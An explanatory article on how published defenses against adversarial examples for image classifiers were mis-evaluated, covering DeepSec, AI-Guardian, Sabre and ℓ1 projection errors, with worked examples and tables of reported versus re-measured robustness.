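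A separate attempt to rebuild the defense had less favorable results. In *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, a master's thesis written at ETH Zurich for TU Wien, Jabary (2025) trained self-ensembles with the defense's original released code. He found the architecture promising but concluded that robustness without any trade-off still requires adversarial training. The thesis is dated 1 January 2025, before both Fort's note and the corrected attack report.

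The training settings leave some doubt about how much this conclusion applies to the original models. The reproduction's Hugging Face page, *self ensembling resnet152*, lists a learning rate of 0.0001 and sixteen epochs of training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan got their best results at about a third of that rate and stressed that a low rate was essential. They also saw robust accuracy peak early in training and then decline, whereas according to the page more epochs would help slightly, which presumably refers to ordinary accuracy. If robustness is this sensitive to training, a reproduction with different settings may lose some of it. However, a method that works only within a narrow range of settings is less useful in practice, and the example of Boytsov and colleagues shows that a model trained at a very low rate may only appear robust.

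### Whether the successful attacks change what people see

Fort also raises an objection that would apply even to a perfect attack. Researchers chose 8/255 on the assumption that a change of this size never alters the true label. He reports that correctly bounded attacks on the self-ensemble often produce images that people misread in the same way as the model. If an attacked image of a house looks like a road to people, a model that classifies it as a road is not obviously wrong, and counting that answer as an error understates the model's robustness.

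The idea is plausible, since Jabary's survey of earlier research cites experiments in which small perturbations misled people who had only a short time to look. The self-ensemble is also a likely place to find the effect, because adversarial changes made against it tend to resemble the target class.

Fort's direct evidence, however, is thin. At a lecture at the Swiss university EPFL in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes to choose from. Most people took the house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the model had. Fort claims that such cases are frequent but gives no count, and two images he selected himself aren't enough to show how often this happens. He also doesn't report how many people answered, whether they could hear one another, or what they would have answered for the unchanged photographs with the same list. That last comparison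 matters because CIFAR images have only 32 by 32 pixels, and some are hard to recognize even without an attack.

A proper test would take every image on which the attack succeeds, mix the attacked versions with the originals, and ask people to label them without knowing which is which. A rough correction to the attack's success rate would be the share of attacked images that people label as the model does, minus the corresponding share for the originals.

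This correction seems unlikely to be large enough to restore the original claims. On CIFAR-10, the model misclassifies 89% of the test images under the corrected attack, including those it got wrong without an attack. The best model on the leaderboard at the time still classified 74% of images correctly under AutoAttack at the same budget. If a perturbation of 8/255 were enough to change the true label of most photographs, it would be hard to explain why that model still gave the original label so often. Fort's objection may well be right for some images, but those ambiguous images would also count against every other defense on the leaderboard.

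## DeepSec: budgets too large to mean anything and attacks too weak for them

The bug in the self-ensemble attack made the defense look weaker, and fixing one loop corrected it. DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defenses, has errors in both directions. It ran some tests at budgets far above the usual ones, which makes defenses look weak. It also used attacks that were weaker than they should have been and never ran them on the defended models, which makes defenses look strong. The published figures combine these errors in unknown proportions.

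### What DeepSec set out to compare

Researchers who propose a defense have to decide which attacks to test it against, and a systematic comparison would help them choose. Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *DEEPSEC*, tried to provide one by rewriting many published methods to work in a single program. They presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. On the project's home page, NESA's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, they list 16 attacks and 13 defenses. The tests had four steps:

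1. Train ordinary, undefended models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and select random images to attack.
2. Run each attack on the undefended model and save the changed images.
3. Train a defended version of the model with each defense.
4. Give the saved images to the defended models and count the correct answers.

Ling and colleagues concluded that all the defenses were "more or less effective against existing attacks". Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, called this false and wrote that most of the defenses have 0% robustness to the best known attacks. He presented his critique as a poster at the same conference.

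### Budgets from 0.1 to 0.6

On CIFAR-10, DeepSec used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, or about 25 and 51 grey levels, while the usual limit is 8. Carlini remarked in an earlier draft that people often struggle to classify CIFAR-10 images with noise of 0.1, and that he knew of no other work testing the dataset at such a high bound.

The budget of 0.1 was a bad choice rather than a bug, since the attacks may well have stayed within it. But results at that budget can't refute claims about smaller ones, and Mądry and colleagues designed their PGD adversarial training for changes of up to 0.031 on CIFAR-10.

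Other DeepSec tables use budgets up to 0.5, and one goes up to 0.6. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image solid grey. At 0.6, a black pixel can rise to 0.6 and a white one can fall to 0.4, so every pixel can reach any value between 0.4 and 0.6. The attacker can then replace any image with any other image at a fifth of its normal contrast. A model good enough to recognize such faint images would score 0%, because the attacker could always show it a faint image of something else.

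Another problem with the table that goes up to 0.6 is that, on MNIST, the attacker succeeds less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. This is impossible for an attacker who uses the budget well, because a budget of 0.6 covers all changes up to that size, including those allowed at 0.2. In the draft, Carlini blames the attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then moves the pixels by the full ε in a single step. At 0.6 it can jump over adversarial examples that are closer to the original. The table therefore shows only the effect of one particular change of size 0.6.

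Carlini's draft also describes the table as a test of detectors, which try to spot attacked images so that the system can reject them. Smaller changes were harder to detect. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would leave most of a large budget unused, but FGSM can't do that.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in a later comparison of defenses, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, by searching for the smallest ε at which FGSM succeeds on each image. If an image counts as broken at that budget and at every larger one, the success rate can't fall as the budget grows.

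It's also unclear which budget DeepSec used for at least one attack, R+FGSM, a variant of FGSM that takes a random step before the gradient step. For CIFAR-10, the paper lists ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, while the instructions for the code suggest ε = 0.1 and α = 0.5. Carlini called this a discrepancy in his draft but left it out of the final critique. The two settings may describe the same attack, because a random step of 0.05 followed by a gradient step of 0.05 adds up to 0.1, half of it random. If so, the real budget was 0.1, and readers who took the paper's ε as the limit would underestimate it by half.

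### Attacks that fell short

DeepSec tested MNIST at its usual budget of 0.3 as well. The size of the budget was not the problem there, but the attacks succeeded less often than they should have:

| Attack on an undefended MNIST model | Success rate in DeepSec | Success rate elsewhere | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's re-implementation, same model |
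| BIM, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier work, other models |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier work, other models |
| JSMA, 10% of pixels | 76% | 95% | CleverHans library, same model |

BIM repeats FGSM in small steps and is closely related to PGD. JSMA has a different kind of budget, often called ℓ0, which limits how many pixels may change but not by how much. On MNIST, 10% of the pixels is 78 pixels.

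The FGSM and JSMA comparisons are the most convincing because they use DeepSec's own model. For the FGSM comparison, Carlini used CleverHans, an established attack library. It did not work with the software DeepSec was built on, so he copied the trained weights into a compatible version of the model. He checked that both versions gave the same predictions with the same confidence on every training and test image. He then ran CleverHans's FGSM and fed the resulting images to the original model, which got 61% of them wrong according to his draft and 66% according to the final critique. FGSM is about the simplest attack there is, but Carlini could not explain what was wrong with DeepSec's implementation.

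He described his JSMA tests in a GitHub issue. DeepSec's code gave him a success rate of 72.3%, close to the published 76%, so the paper had reported the code's performance fairly accurately. He then ran DeepSec's JSMA and the CleverHans code it was based on against a solid black image, with each of the ten digits as the target. The two programs returned substantially different images.

The evidence on BIM and PGD is less direct because the 100% figures come from other models. Still, it would be surprising if an undefended MNIST network resisted a working PGD attack on more than one image in six at this budget. According to Carlini's draft, the paper also leaves out the number of iterations for the gradient-based attacks, so readers can't calculate whether the steps were enough to reach the limit.

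### Variation between runs

DeepSec's FGSM results also varied between runs. Carlini ran the attack 16 times and found a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8%. The published 30.4% is typical of those runs, but the other implementation's 66% is almost five standard deviations above the mean, so this variation can't explain the gap.

A spread this wide is odd because FGSM has no random element, so repeated runs on the same model and images should agree almost exactly. Even drawing a new set of 1,000 images each time, the number DeepSec used for CIFAR-10, would give a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Retraining the model between runs might account for the rest. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, is another possible cause. If the code left it on during the attack, the results would vary and the attack could also be weaker.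 Carlini doesn't identify a cause.

The DeepSec paper has no error bars, and Carlini points out that many of its comparisons between attacks would not be statistically significant with this much variation. If two attacks are each run once and both have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, the difference between their results has a standard deviation of 6.8 × √2, or about 9.6 points, so they would have to differ by about 19 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Carlini doesn't report how much BIM and PGD vary, but if they vary as much as FGSM, the 6.8-point difference between them in the table above doesn't show which is stronger.

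Running each attack 16 times and averaging would lower the threshold to just under 5 points. But it would not bring FGSM any closer to 66%, because every run uses the same faulty code.

### Attacks made for a different model

All these success rates are for undefended models. DeepSec tested the defenses by reusing the images saved from those attacks, which Carlini considers a basic flaw.

An attack such as PGD follows the gradient of one particular model, but a defended model has different weights and misclassifies different inputs. The defended model may classify the saved image correctly even though running the attack on that model would have found another harmful change within the same budget. Accuracy on replayed images can therefore be a very loose upper bound on robust accuracy. Even an undefended network would probably classify some of the replayed images correctly if it were retrained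 from a different random start.

In his draft, Carlini compares this to a computer that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. Existing malware would fail on such a machine, but only because nobody had written malware for it.

Ling and colleagues described their tests as "non-adaptive and white-box". Non-adaptive attacks are a weak but legitimate test. A white-box attack has to run on the defended model itself, but DeepSec's attacker had no access to that model, not even to query it. The results therefore measure only how well attacks transfer from one model to another.

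The replay also distorted the comparison between attacks, because DeepSec replayed only the images that had fooled the undefended model. LLC is a single-step attack that pushes an image towards the class the model considers least likely, and ILLC is its much stronger iterative version. On CIFAR-10, LLC fooled the undefended model on 134 of 1,000 images, while ILLC fooled it on all 1,000. Against the model with PGD adversarial training, DeepSec reports success rates of 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC, which makes LLC look more than twice as strong.

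But 39% of 134 is about 52 images, and 16.3% of 1,000 is 163, so ILLC fooled the defended model on about three times as many images as LLC did. DeepSec did not test the defended model on the other 866 LLC images. Few of those would probably have fooled it, since they had already failed on the undefended model.

### Errors in both directions

| Error | Effect on how the defenses look |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 | Weaker than at their intended budget |
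| Tests in norms that a defense doesn't claim to cover | Weaker |
| Faulty version of PGD adversarial training | Weaker than the original defense |
| Replaying only images that fooled the undefended model | Usually weaker |
| Attack code that falls short of full strength | Stronger |
| Attacks never run on the defended models | Stronger |

Carlini found three differences between DeepSec's PGD adversarial training and the original method. DeepSec trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images, while the original uses only attacked ones. It used a small network, although Mądry and colleagues had stressed that the method needs a large one. It also made only 20 passes through the training data, compared with 83 in the original.

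These errors don't simply cancel out. Nobody knows how large each one is, and their sizes probably differ between defenses. An oversized budget most hurts a defense that works well up to 0.031 and then fails quickly, while replaying old images most helps a defense that moves the model's mistakes without removing them, so even the ranking of the defenses is unreliable. DeepSec rated NAT, a simpler form of adversarial training, above PGD adversarial training, although researchers who attacked both defenses directly had found the opposite.

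### What the averages hide

DeepSec ranked defenses by average accuracy over all attacks, which put NAT first on CIFAR-10. An average suits random faults, but an attacker can choose the method that works best. Suppose one defense keeps 90% accuracy under nine attacks and 0% under a tenth, while another keeps 60% under all ten. The first has the higher average, 81% compared with 60%, even though anyone who knows the tenth attack can defeat it every time.

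Taking the lowest accuracy in each column would be better, but it can still overstate robustness. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy but succeed on entirely different images, an attacker who tries both leaves only 20%.

DeepSec's averages also combined different threat models. Carlini explains that an average robustness of 60% would describe an attacker who picks a norm at random, with a 50% chance of ℓ∞, 45% of ℓ2 and 5% of ℓ0. The attacker then picks a random attack of that kind and fails 60% of the time. No real attacker would do this. The weights in a plain average depend on how many attacks of each kind the platform includes, so adding a useless attack would raise every defense's score.

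Some of the attacks had no fixed budget. Like FAB, they look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so they should always succeed if the change is allowed to be large enough. Carlini argues in his draft that the useful result for such an attack is the size of the change it needed, not its success rate.

Averaging makes these problems harder to notice. A reader who sees PGD fail on 17.6% of images against an undefended model may suspect the code. In an average, that weak attack raises the figure and an oversized budget elsewhere lowers it, so the result looks plausible. Dong and colleagues cite Carlini's objections and use full accuracy-budget curves instead of averages. They also use the original code and trained models from each defense's authors to avoid reimplementation errors.

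### What happened after the critique

Carlini advised researchers to disregard DeepSec's main results, except as evidence about transfer, and not to evaluate defenses with the platform until someone had confirmed that all its methods were correct. He had examined four of the 16 attacks and one of the 13 defenses and found a significant flaw in each. The sample wasn't random, so it doesn't show that the other methods were faulty.

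DeepSec's budgets may largely explain its conclusion that ℓ∞ attacks transfer much better than ℓ2 and ℓ0 attacks. An ℓ∞ attack at 0.1 changes an image heavily, whereas many ℓ2 attacks look for the smallest change that fools the first model. The heavier change would probably fool a second model more often. DeepSec's only ℓ0 attack, JSMA, was also one of the four attacks that Carlini found to be faulty.

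Ling and colleagues invite bug reports and improved implementations on the project's home page. In the code repository, they say they reorganized all the code "for better readability and adaptability", but they don't mention repaired attacks or new results. According to Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC* entry, the code last changed on 21 May 2019, the month of Carlini's final critique, and 15 issues were still open in August 2024. The home page labels the download "Version 0.0" and has no correction notice. Neither the home page nor the repository's front page lists which criticisms Ling and colleagues accepted, disputed or fixed. Anyone who downloads DeepSec now would have to compare its attacks with another library's to find out whether they work.

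## Sabre and AI-Guardian: impossible robustness at large budgets

DeepSec's attack succeeded less often on MNIST at a budget of 0.6 than at 0.2, so readers could tell from two published numbers that the test had gone wrong. An accuracy-budget curve, which plots robust accuracy against budget, allows more checks of this kind. At very large budgets, the pixel range nearly determines the true robust accuracy, which is unknown at most other budgets. If a published curve is far from the expected values at these large budgets, readers can tell that the evaluation is broken without reading the code.

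The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had also published DeepSec, accepted two defenses with such curves, AI-Guardian in 2023 and Sabre in 2024. Carlini pointed out the impossible results in both papers and then broke both defenses.

### A budget of 2.5 on pixels limited to 1.0

Carlini's blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024) describes a plot in which attacks succeed only about 30% of the time even at the largest ℓ∞ budget, 2.5, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1. The post identifies the defense only by conference and year. But Carlini had criticized the same results a year earlier in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), and he cites AI-Guardian in his attack paper on Sabre, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024). The 2023 paper gives the budget as 2.0, but the difference doesn't matter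 because any budget above 1.0 allows exactly the same changes as 1.0.

With a budget of 1.0, an attacker can replace any image with any other, so the success rate should be 100%. This holds even though AI-Guardian keeps part of its model secret, because an attacker can swap a picture of a 3 for a picture of a 7 without knowing anything about the model. The more accurately the model classifies ordinary digits, the more reliably the swap works.

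At a budget of 1.0, a harmful change exists for every image, so the plot also shows how weak the attacks were. On MNIST, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size (AutoPGD) succeeded less than 10% of the time at that budget. It succeeded 20% of the time at 0.75, and this drop in success at the larger budget is a separate warning sign, like the one in DeepSec's results. Carlini found several such drops in each of the paper's plots.

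A success rate of 30% would still be impossible if the plot's budgets applied to standardized MNIST images. Standardization usually divides MNIST pixel values by about 0.308, so budgets of 2.0 and 2.5 would correspond to 0.62 and 0.77 on the 0-to-1 scale. Both are above 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image solid grey. Carlini, who had the defense's source code, took the valid range to be 0 to 1.

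The AI-Guardian paper also reported that an attacker who can overwrite the central 90% of an image succeeds less than 15% of the time. In 2023, Carlini called this exceptionally unlikely but not mathematically impossible, since a model could in principle classify images by their edges. In the post, he called it impossible. For MNIST, it is close to impossible, because almost every digit lies entirely within the central 90% and the strip around it is nearly always black. Pasting the center of a 7 into a picture of a 3 therefore gives an exact copy of the 7, which an accurate model will label "7".

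### How AI-Guardian failed at its normal budget

These results showed that the attacks were weak. Carlini still had to attack the defense to find out how robust it was at a normal budget.

AI-Guardian uses a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a model shows only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Attackers normally plant backdoors, but Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023), in *AI-Guardian*, planted one on purpose. They train a model f to label ordinary images correctly and to give images with the trigger a different label, according to a secret reshuffling P of the classes. If y is the correct label, M marks the pixels that the trigger leaves visible and Z is the trigger's pattern, then:

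```
t(x)     = M · x + (1 − M) · Z        add the trigger to the image
f(x)     = y                          ordinary images get the correct label
f(t(x))  = P(y)                       images with the trigger get the reshuffled label
g(x)     = P⁻¹( f(t(x)) )             the defended model undoes the reshuffling
```

The defended model adds the trigger to every input. Zhu and colleagues found that the trigger usually overrides adversarial changes made by an attacker who doesn't know it. They reported that the defense cut the average attack success rate from 97.3% to 3.2% while lowering ordinary accuracy by only 0.9%. They also found that existing backdoor detection tools could not recover the trigger, but according to Carlini, they never tried to extract it by querying the defended model.

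Under the defense's own threat model, the attacker has full access to f and can see the scores that g gives to any image. Carlini recovered the three secrets in turn:

1. To find M, he queried g with a black image and then with images that each had one pixel switched on. If a pixel had no effect on the scores, the trigger covered it. For MNIST this takes 785 queries.
2. To find P, he looked for a single change that would turn images of one class into another, and allowed only ten steps for each pair of classes. Training had taught f to confuse each class with its reshuffled partner, so the easiest target for each class revealed the partner.
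3. To find Z, he used gradient descent to fit a pattern that reproduced the scores he had already collected.

Each stage worked perfectly on 100 models he had trained with different secrets. Once the secrets were known, an ordinary gradient attack could target the whole defense. On the official models, at the defense's own MNIST budget of 0.25, it produced the attacker's chosen label for 92% of images and reduced accuracy to 0%. The paper's introduction describes this as a fall in robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%. The 8% appears to be the share of images that did not get the chosen label, so 0% is the figure to compare with robust accuracy elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that the attack works.

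### Sabre's two impossible results

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a different kind of defense, which cleans each image before passing it to a classifier. One stage filters the image's spatial frequencies (its coarse and fine patterns), and a neural network then reconstructs the input. Diallo and Patras designed it to withstand white-box attackers.

Carlini's post reproduces a curve in which Sabre keeps more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same grey square, so Carlini put the maximum possible accuracy at 10%. The maximum is slightly higher, about 11%, because that share of MNIST's test digits are ones, and a model that always labels the grey square "1" would get those right. Randomness in the defense can't raise the maximum. A random model may label the square differently on different tries, but its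 label probabilities don't depend on the original digit, so its average accuracy is still at most about 11%.

A correct accuracy curve for a good MNIST defense must therefore fall steeply. The strongest published defenses have a reported accuracy of about 95% at a perturbation budget of 0.3, according to Carlini. Even their accuracy must drop to 11% or less by 0.5.

The other impossible result is in a table in the Sabre paper, which lists 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. An attacker is always free to change nothing, so robust accuracy can't be higher than ordinary accuracy. The two figures would be compatible if the second counted only images that the model classified correctly without an attack, because 94% of those would be 0.94 × 83%, or 78% of all images. But Diallo and Patras explained the result differently, saying that their defense had removed noise from the inputs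 and so made them easier to classify.

Carlini answered that an "attack" that returned the original image would then be stronger than the attacks in the paper. Noise removal may have raised accuracy on those images, but the figure is still not a valid measure of robustness, because an evaluation that counted the unchanged image as one of the attacker's options would have reported at most 83%.

The table below compares the published results with the limits. It assumes that an attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer.

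| ℓ∞ budget, pixels from 0 to 1 | What a strong enough attack must achieve | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Accuracy no higher than without an attack | Sabre: 94% under attack, 83% without |
| 0.5, MNIST | Accuracy of about 11% or less | Sabre: over 60% |
| 0.75, MNIST | Success rate of about 88% or more | AI-Guardian: 20% with AutoPGD |
| 1.0, MNIST | Success rate of 100% | AI-Guardian: under 10% with AutoPGD |
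| 2.0 | Same as at 1.0 | AI-Guardian: no attack above 30% |

### The wrapper that spoiled Sabre's gradients

Sabre's impossible curve came from a fault in the gradients, not a wrong budget. The attack could use the full 0.5, but the fault kept it from finding the harmful changes within that limit.

To attack a defended model with PGD, an attacker must calculate how changing each pixel affects the loss after the image passes through the defense. Some processing steps make this difficult. Rounding, for example, gives the same output for a range of inputs, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. As with the self-ensemble, attackers can get around such steps by computing gradients through an approximation, a method called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). The code that swaps in the approximation is called a wrapper, and it often computes the gradient as if the step returned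 its input unchanged.

Sabre's evaluation code put such a wrapper around the defense's whole cleaning transformation. The transformation already had a useful gradient, which the wrapper replaced with a poor estimate. Removing the wrapper required changing one line and reduced robust accuracy to 0%. The wrapper affects only the gradients, so the model still gives every image the same label without it, and removing it did not weaken the defense.

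Suppose a filter replaces each of two pixels with their average, and the loss rises by 3 for each unit increase in the first filtered value and falls by 2 for each unit increase in the second. If the wrapper ignores the filter when computing the gradient, the attack raises the first pixel and lowers the second. But each pixel contributes half of both filtered values, so the true gradient is 0.5 for each pixel, and the attack should raise both.

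| | With the wrapper | With the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the two pixels | (3, −2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Change made by the attack | (+ε, −ε) | (+ε, +ε) |
| Change left after the filter | (0, 0) | (+ε, +ε) |
| Effect on the loss | none | +ε |

Both attacks change both pixels by the full ε, but in the first case the filter removes the whole change before it reaches the classifier. Measuring the size of the perturbation would not reveal this fault, because every pixel can be at its limit while the classifier's input stays the same.

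Sabre's filter is more complicated than an average of two pixels, but any filter that removes fine detail can have the same effect. The wrapped attack may add patterns that the filter removes, whereas an attack using the true gradient tends to add patterns that the filter keeps.

### The later versions of Sabre's code

When Carlini reported the bug, Diallo and Patras replied that their first code release had been incomplete and published a new version, which contained a rounding step that the paper had not described. The new evaluation had the opposite fault from the first, because it left out a wrapper that rounding needs. Carlini added the wrapper, again by changing a single line.

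| Version of the code | What Diallo and Patras changed | What Carlini changed | Robust accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | – | Removed the wrapper around the cleaning steps | 0% |
| Second version | Added a rounding step | Added a wrapper around the rounding | Below baseline levels |
| Third version, late May 2024 | Replaced or added about 300 lines | Disabled one line during the attack | 0% |

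Diallo and Patras said they left the extra details out of the paper because space was limited and that these details were not fundamental to the method. Carlini accepted that released code can have bugs but objected that the two parts of this reply contradict each other. If the rounding is unnecessary, the method in the paper has 0% robust accuracy, and if it is necessary, the paper should have described it.

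The lines of code in his post suggest that the rounding had a large effect. The step rounds values to one decimal place if the defense's ε setting is below 0.08 and to whole numbers if it is above. If it works on pixels from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.3 turns every pixel black or white. An attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7, but rounding restores both to their original values. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so this step alone would undo most of an attack.

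Rounding would help much less on CIFAR-10. Colour photographs contain pixel values across the whole range, and a budget of 8/255 can push roughly 60% of them over the nearest rounding boundary. Each of those values then changes by 0.1, about three times the budget. Diallo and Patras later told Carlini that the second version needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10, possibly for this reason.

The defense takes ε as an input. If this is the attacker's budget, each point on the curve may describe a slightly different defense, and a defender wouldn't know that budget in practice. But this can't explain 60% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, because the ceiling of about 11% applies to every model.

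For the same reason, an incomplete release can't explain the published results. A missing component could only make the released defense weaker than the one Diallo and Patras tested, and no correct evaluation of any defense could produce the curve in their paper.

Carlini waited six weeks for the adjustment, emailed Diallo and Patras six times and asked the conference's program chairs for help. He then published his post and the first version of his attack paper on 6 May 2024, about two weeks before the conference. The third version of the code arrived three weeks later. It also contained changes the Sabre paper did not describe, and Carlini's attack worked again. He last revised the attack paper on 1 July.

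### GPT-4 and the checklist

The conference's reviewers missed the impossible results in both papers. Carlini suggested that they either lacked the necessary knowledge or were too overworked to apply it. He also tested whether a language model could have done better. He had already used GPT-4 to write all the code for his attack on AI-Guardian, although he thought he could have written it faster himself.

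He gave GPT-4 the evaluation checklist that he and his colleagues had published in 2019, together with a screenshot from the Sabre paper. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* reproduces the prompt and the answers. GPT-4 identified both problems, namely that accuracy was far above random guessing at a budget of 0.5 and that it was higher under attack than without one. The checklist states that accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing at high distortion, but GPT-4 still had to connect this rule to the published results.

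GPT-4 seems to have misread the curve. It estimated Sabre's accuracy at a budget of 0.5 as 92.66%, while Carlini's post gives "over 60%". Nobody can normally read a plot to two decimal places, so the model may have taken the number from elsewhere on the page or hallucinated it. Carlini's figure is more credible. The difference is harmless here because both figures are far above 11%, but on a curve closer to the limit, a 30-point misreading could easily cause a false alarm or hide a real problem.

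The test covered one paper whose errors Carlini already knew about. It shows that a reviewer with the checklist and a few minutes could have caught them, which is embarrassing for the conference. It doesn't show how often GPT-4 would raise false alarms about sound papers, which a program committee would need to know before relying on it. False alarms are a real possibility, because Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient" and that some of the strongest known defenses don't satisfy every item. A better test would mix sound and broken papers and include some whose faults can't be seen in a plot. GPT-4 is also an old model, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how current models would do.

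Automated review can also miss these errors. A website that publishes AI-written reviews of conference talks calls Sabre a "genuinely impactful and well-engineered defense" in its review of Diallo and Patras's presentation. The review repeats the claim that Sabre closes the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy, and mentions neither the impossible results nor Carlini's attack. The comparison with GPT-4 is loose, because the site doesn't name the model it used and the review covers a talk rather than the paper. But the model may have done worse simply because nobody gave it the checklist or asked it to check the numbers.

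## ℓ1 and Wasserstein attacks that missed part of the allowed set

Sabre's evaluation used the right budget but followed bad gradients. Even with the right budget and good gradients, an attack can be too weak if its projection step keeps returning images well inside the limit. The usual ℓ1 attacks had this fault until 2021, and the first Wasserstein attack on images had a worse version of it. The accuracies measured with these attacks were mostly valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, but some were far too high.

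### Projecting first and clipping afterwards

Under an ℓ1 budget, the allowed set is the overlap of the ℓ1 ball of radius ε around the original image and the box of images with values from 0 to 1. PGD has to return to this set after each gradient step. SLIDE (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) and a similar attack (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) first projected onto the ball, ignoring the limits on pixel values, and then clipped the result to the range from 0 to 1.

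*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that projecting onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipping to the valid pixel range leaves budget unused, because the projection can assign part of the shared budget to changes that clipping then removes.

Suppose an image has two pixels, (0.9, 0.5), and the ℓ1 budget is 0.6. A gradient step moves the image to (1.6, 1.0), which changes the pixels by 0.7 and 0.5, or 1.2 in total. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball reduces both changes by 0.3 and gives (1.3, 0.7). This leaves the first pixel with a change of 0.4, but it can increase by only 0.1 before reaching the maximum of 1. Clipping to [0, 1] therefore gives (1.0, 0.7), which uses only 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, half the budget.

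The exact projection gives (1.0, 1.0). This uses the whole budget (0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6) and raises the second pixel by 0.5 instead of 0.2.

For a proposed point u and an original x, Croce and Hein's solution can be written like this:

```
dᵢ = |uᵢ − xᵢ|                       proposed change
γᵢ = 1 − xᵢ  if uᵢ > xᵢ, else xᵢ     room left in that direction
wᵢ = max(0, min(dᵢ − λ, γᵢ))         change actually made

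λ = 0 if Σ min(dᵢ, γᵢ) ≤ ε; otherwise choose λ so that Σ wᵢ = ε
```

The older method gives the same formula for wᵢ but with a different λ. It chooses λ so that Σ max(0, dᵢ − λ) = ε, which ignores the room γᵢ, so it often cuts every change too much. In the example, it uses λ = 0.3 when the right value is 0. Finding the right λ requires sorting the pixels, which takes on the order of d log d operations for d values. Projecting onto the ball alone takes about as long, so the approximation saves little time.

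Write P(u) for the exact projection and A(u) for the older one. Croce and Hein's lemma states that for every proposed point

‖P(u) − x‖₁ ≥ ‖A(u) − x‖₁.

This follows from the formula, because a smaller λ never makes any change smaller. When u is over budget and its projection onto the ball leaves the pixel range, the inequality is strict if either the exact projection uses all of ε or u changes at least one pixel to a value within the range.

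Croce and Hein describe the approximation as hiding parts of the allowed set, although every allowed image can still be reached because both methods leave a point unchanged if it already satisfies the limits. But an attack near the edge of its budget overshoots at many steps, and the older method then moves it too far back towards the original.

The lemma explains why an attack with the older projection would tend to stay away from the edge of the budget, where the most harmful images usually are. It doesn't guarantee that the exact projection finds a more harmful image at any given step, because it concerns distance, not loss.

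Clipping first and then projecting onto the ball avoids wasting budget. Projecting onto the ball only moves pixels back towards their original values, so it can't push them out of range again. The result uses as much of the budget as the exact projection does, but it isn't always the nearest allowed point. If the budget in the example were 0.3, the exact projection would give (1.0, 0.7) and clipping first would give (0.9, 0.8). Both use 0.3, but clipping first drops the change to the first pixel, which was the larger of the two proposed changes. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, clip first in an attack that also limits each pixel separately, and they report an exact projection as a control.

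### What the corrected attack did to published models

Croce and Hein simulated the two projections on random images. When a step changed fewer than about 50 values, the older projection returned points far inside the ball, while the exact one returned points on its surface. On CIFAR-10, SLIDE changes about 31 of the 3,072 values per step, so the fault affected it badly.

Croce and Hein then isolated the projection's effect on real attacks by running each attack with both projections, for 100 steps on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and two robust models. The exact projection gave better results in almost every case. It improved the two older attacks only slightly and their new attack, ℓ1-APGD, much more.

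ℓ1-APGD also differs from SLIDE in how it chooses its steps. If pixels had no range, the best single step would put the whole budget of 12 on the value with the steepest gradient. In a real image, that value soon reaches black or white, so the best step fills it up, moves on to the next steepest and continues until the budget runs out. For random images and a budget of 12, this takes about 25 values on average, but the number varies from image to image. SLIDE always changes the same number. ℓ1-APGD starts with a fifth of all values and narrows its steps as the search goes on, and it adjusts the step size too. With 100 steps each, it left lower accuracy than SLIDE on 11 of 12 models. The exception was a defense known to mask its gradients.

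Croce and Hein combined ℓ1-APGD with FAB and an ℓ1 version of Square to make an ℓ1 AutoAttack, and compared its results with earlier published figures. Five of the models they tested had such figures: two by Maini and colleagues, with the training methods AVG and MSD, and one each by Madaan and colleagues, Xu and Yang, and Kim and colleagues. The re-measured figures in the table come from 1,000 test images.

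| CIFAR-10 model, ℓ1 budget 12 | Reported robust accuracy | Under SLIDE, 10 restarts | Under ℓ1 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0% | 55.1% | 51.9% |
| Maini and colleagues, AVG | 54.0% | 52.3% | 46.8% |
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | 53.0% | 51.7% | 46.5% |
| Xu and Yang | 59.6% | 13.9% | 7.6% |
| Kim and colleagues (retrained) | 81.2% | 19.9% | 15.1% |

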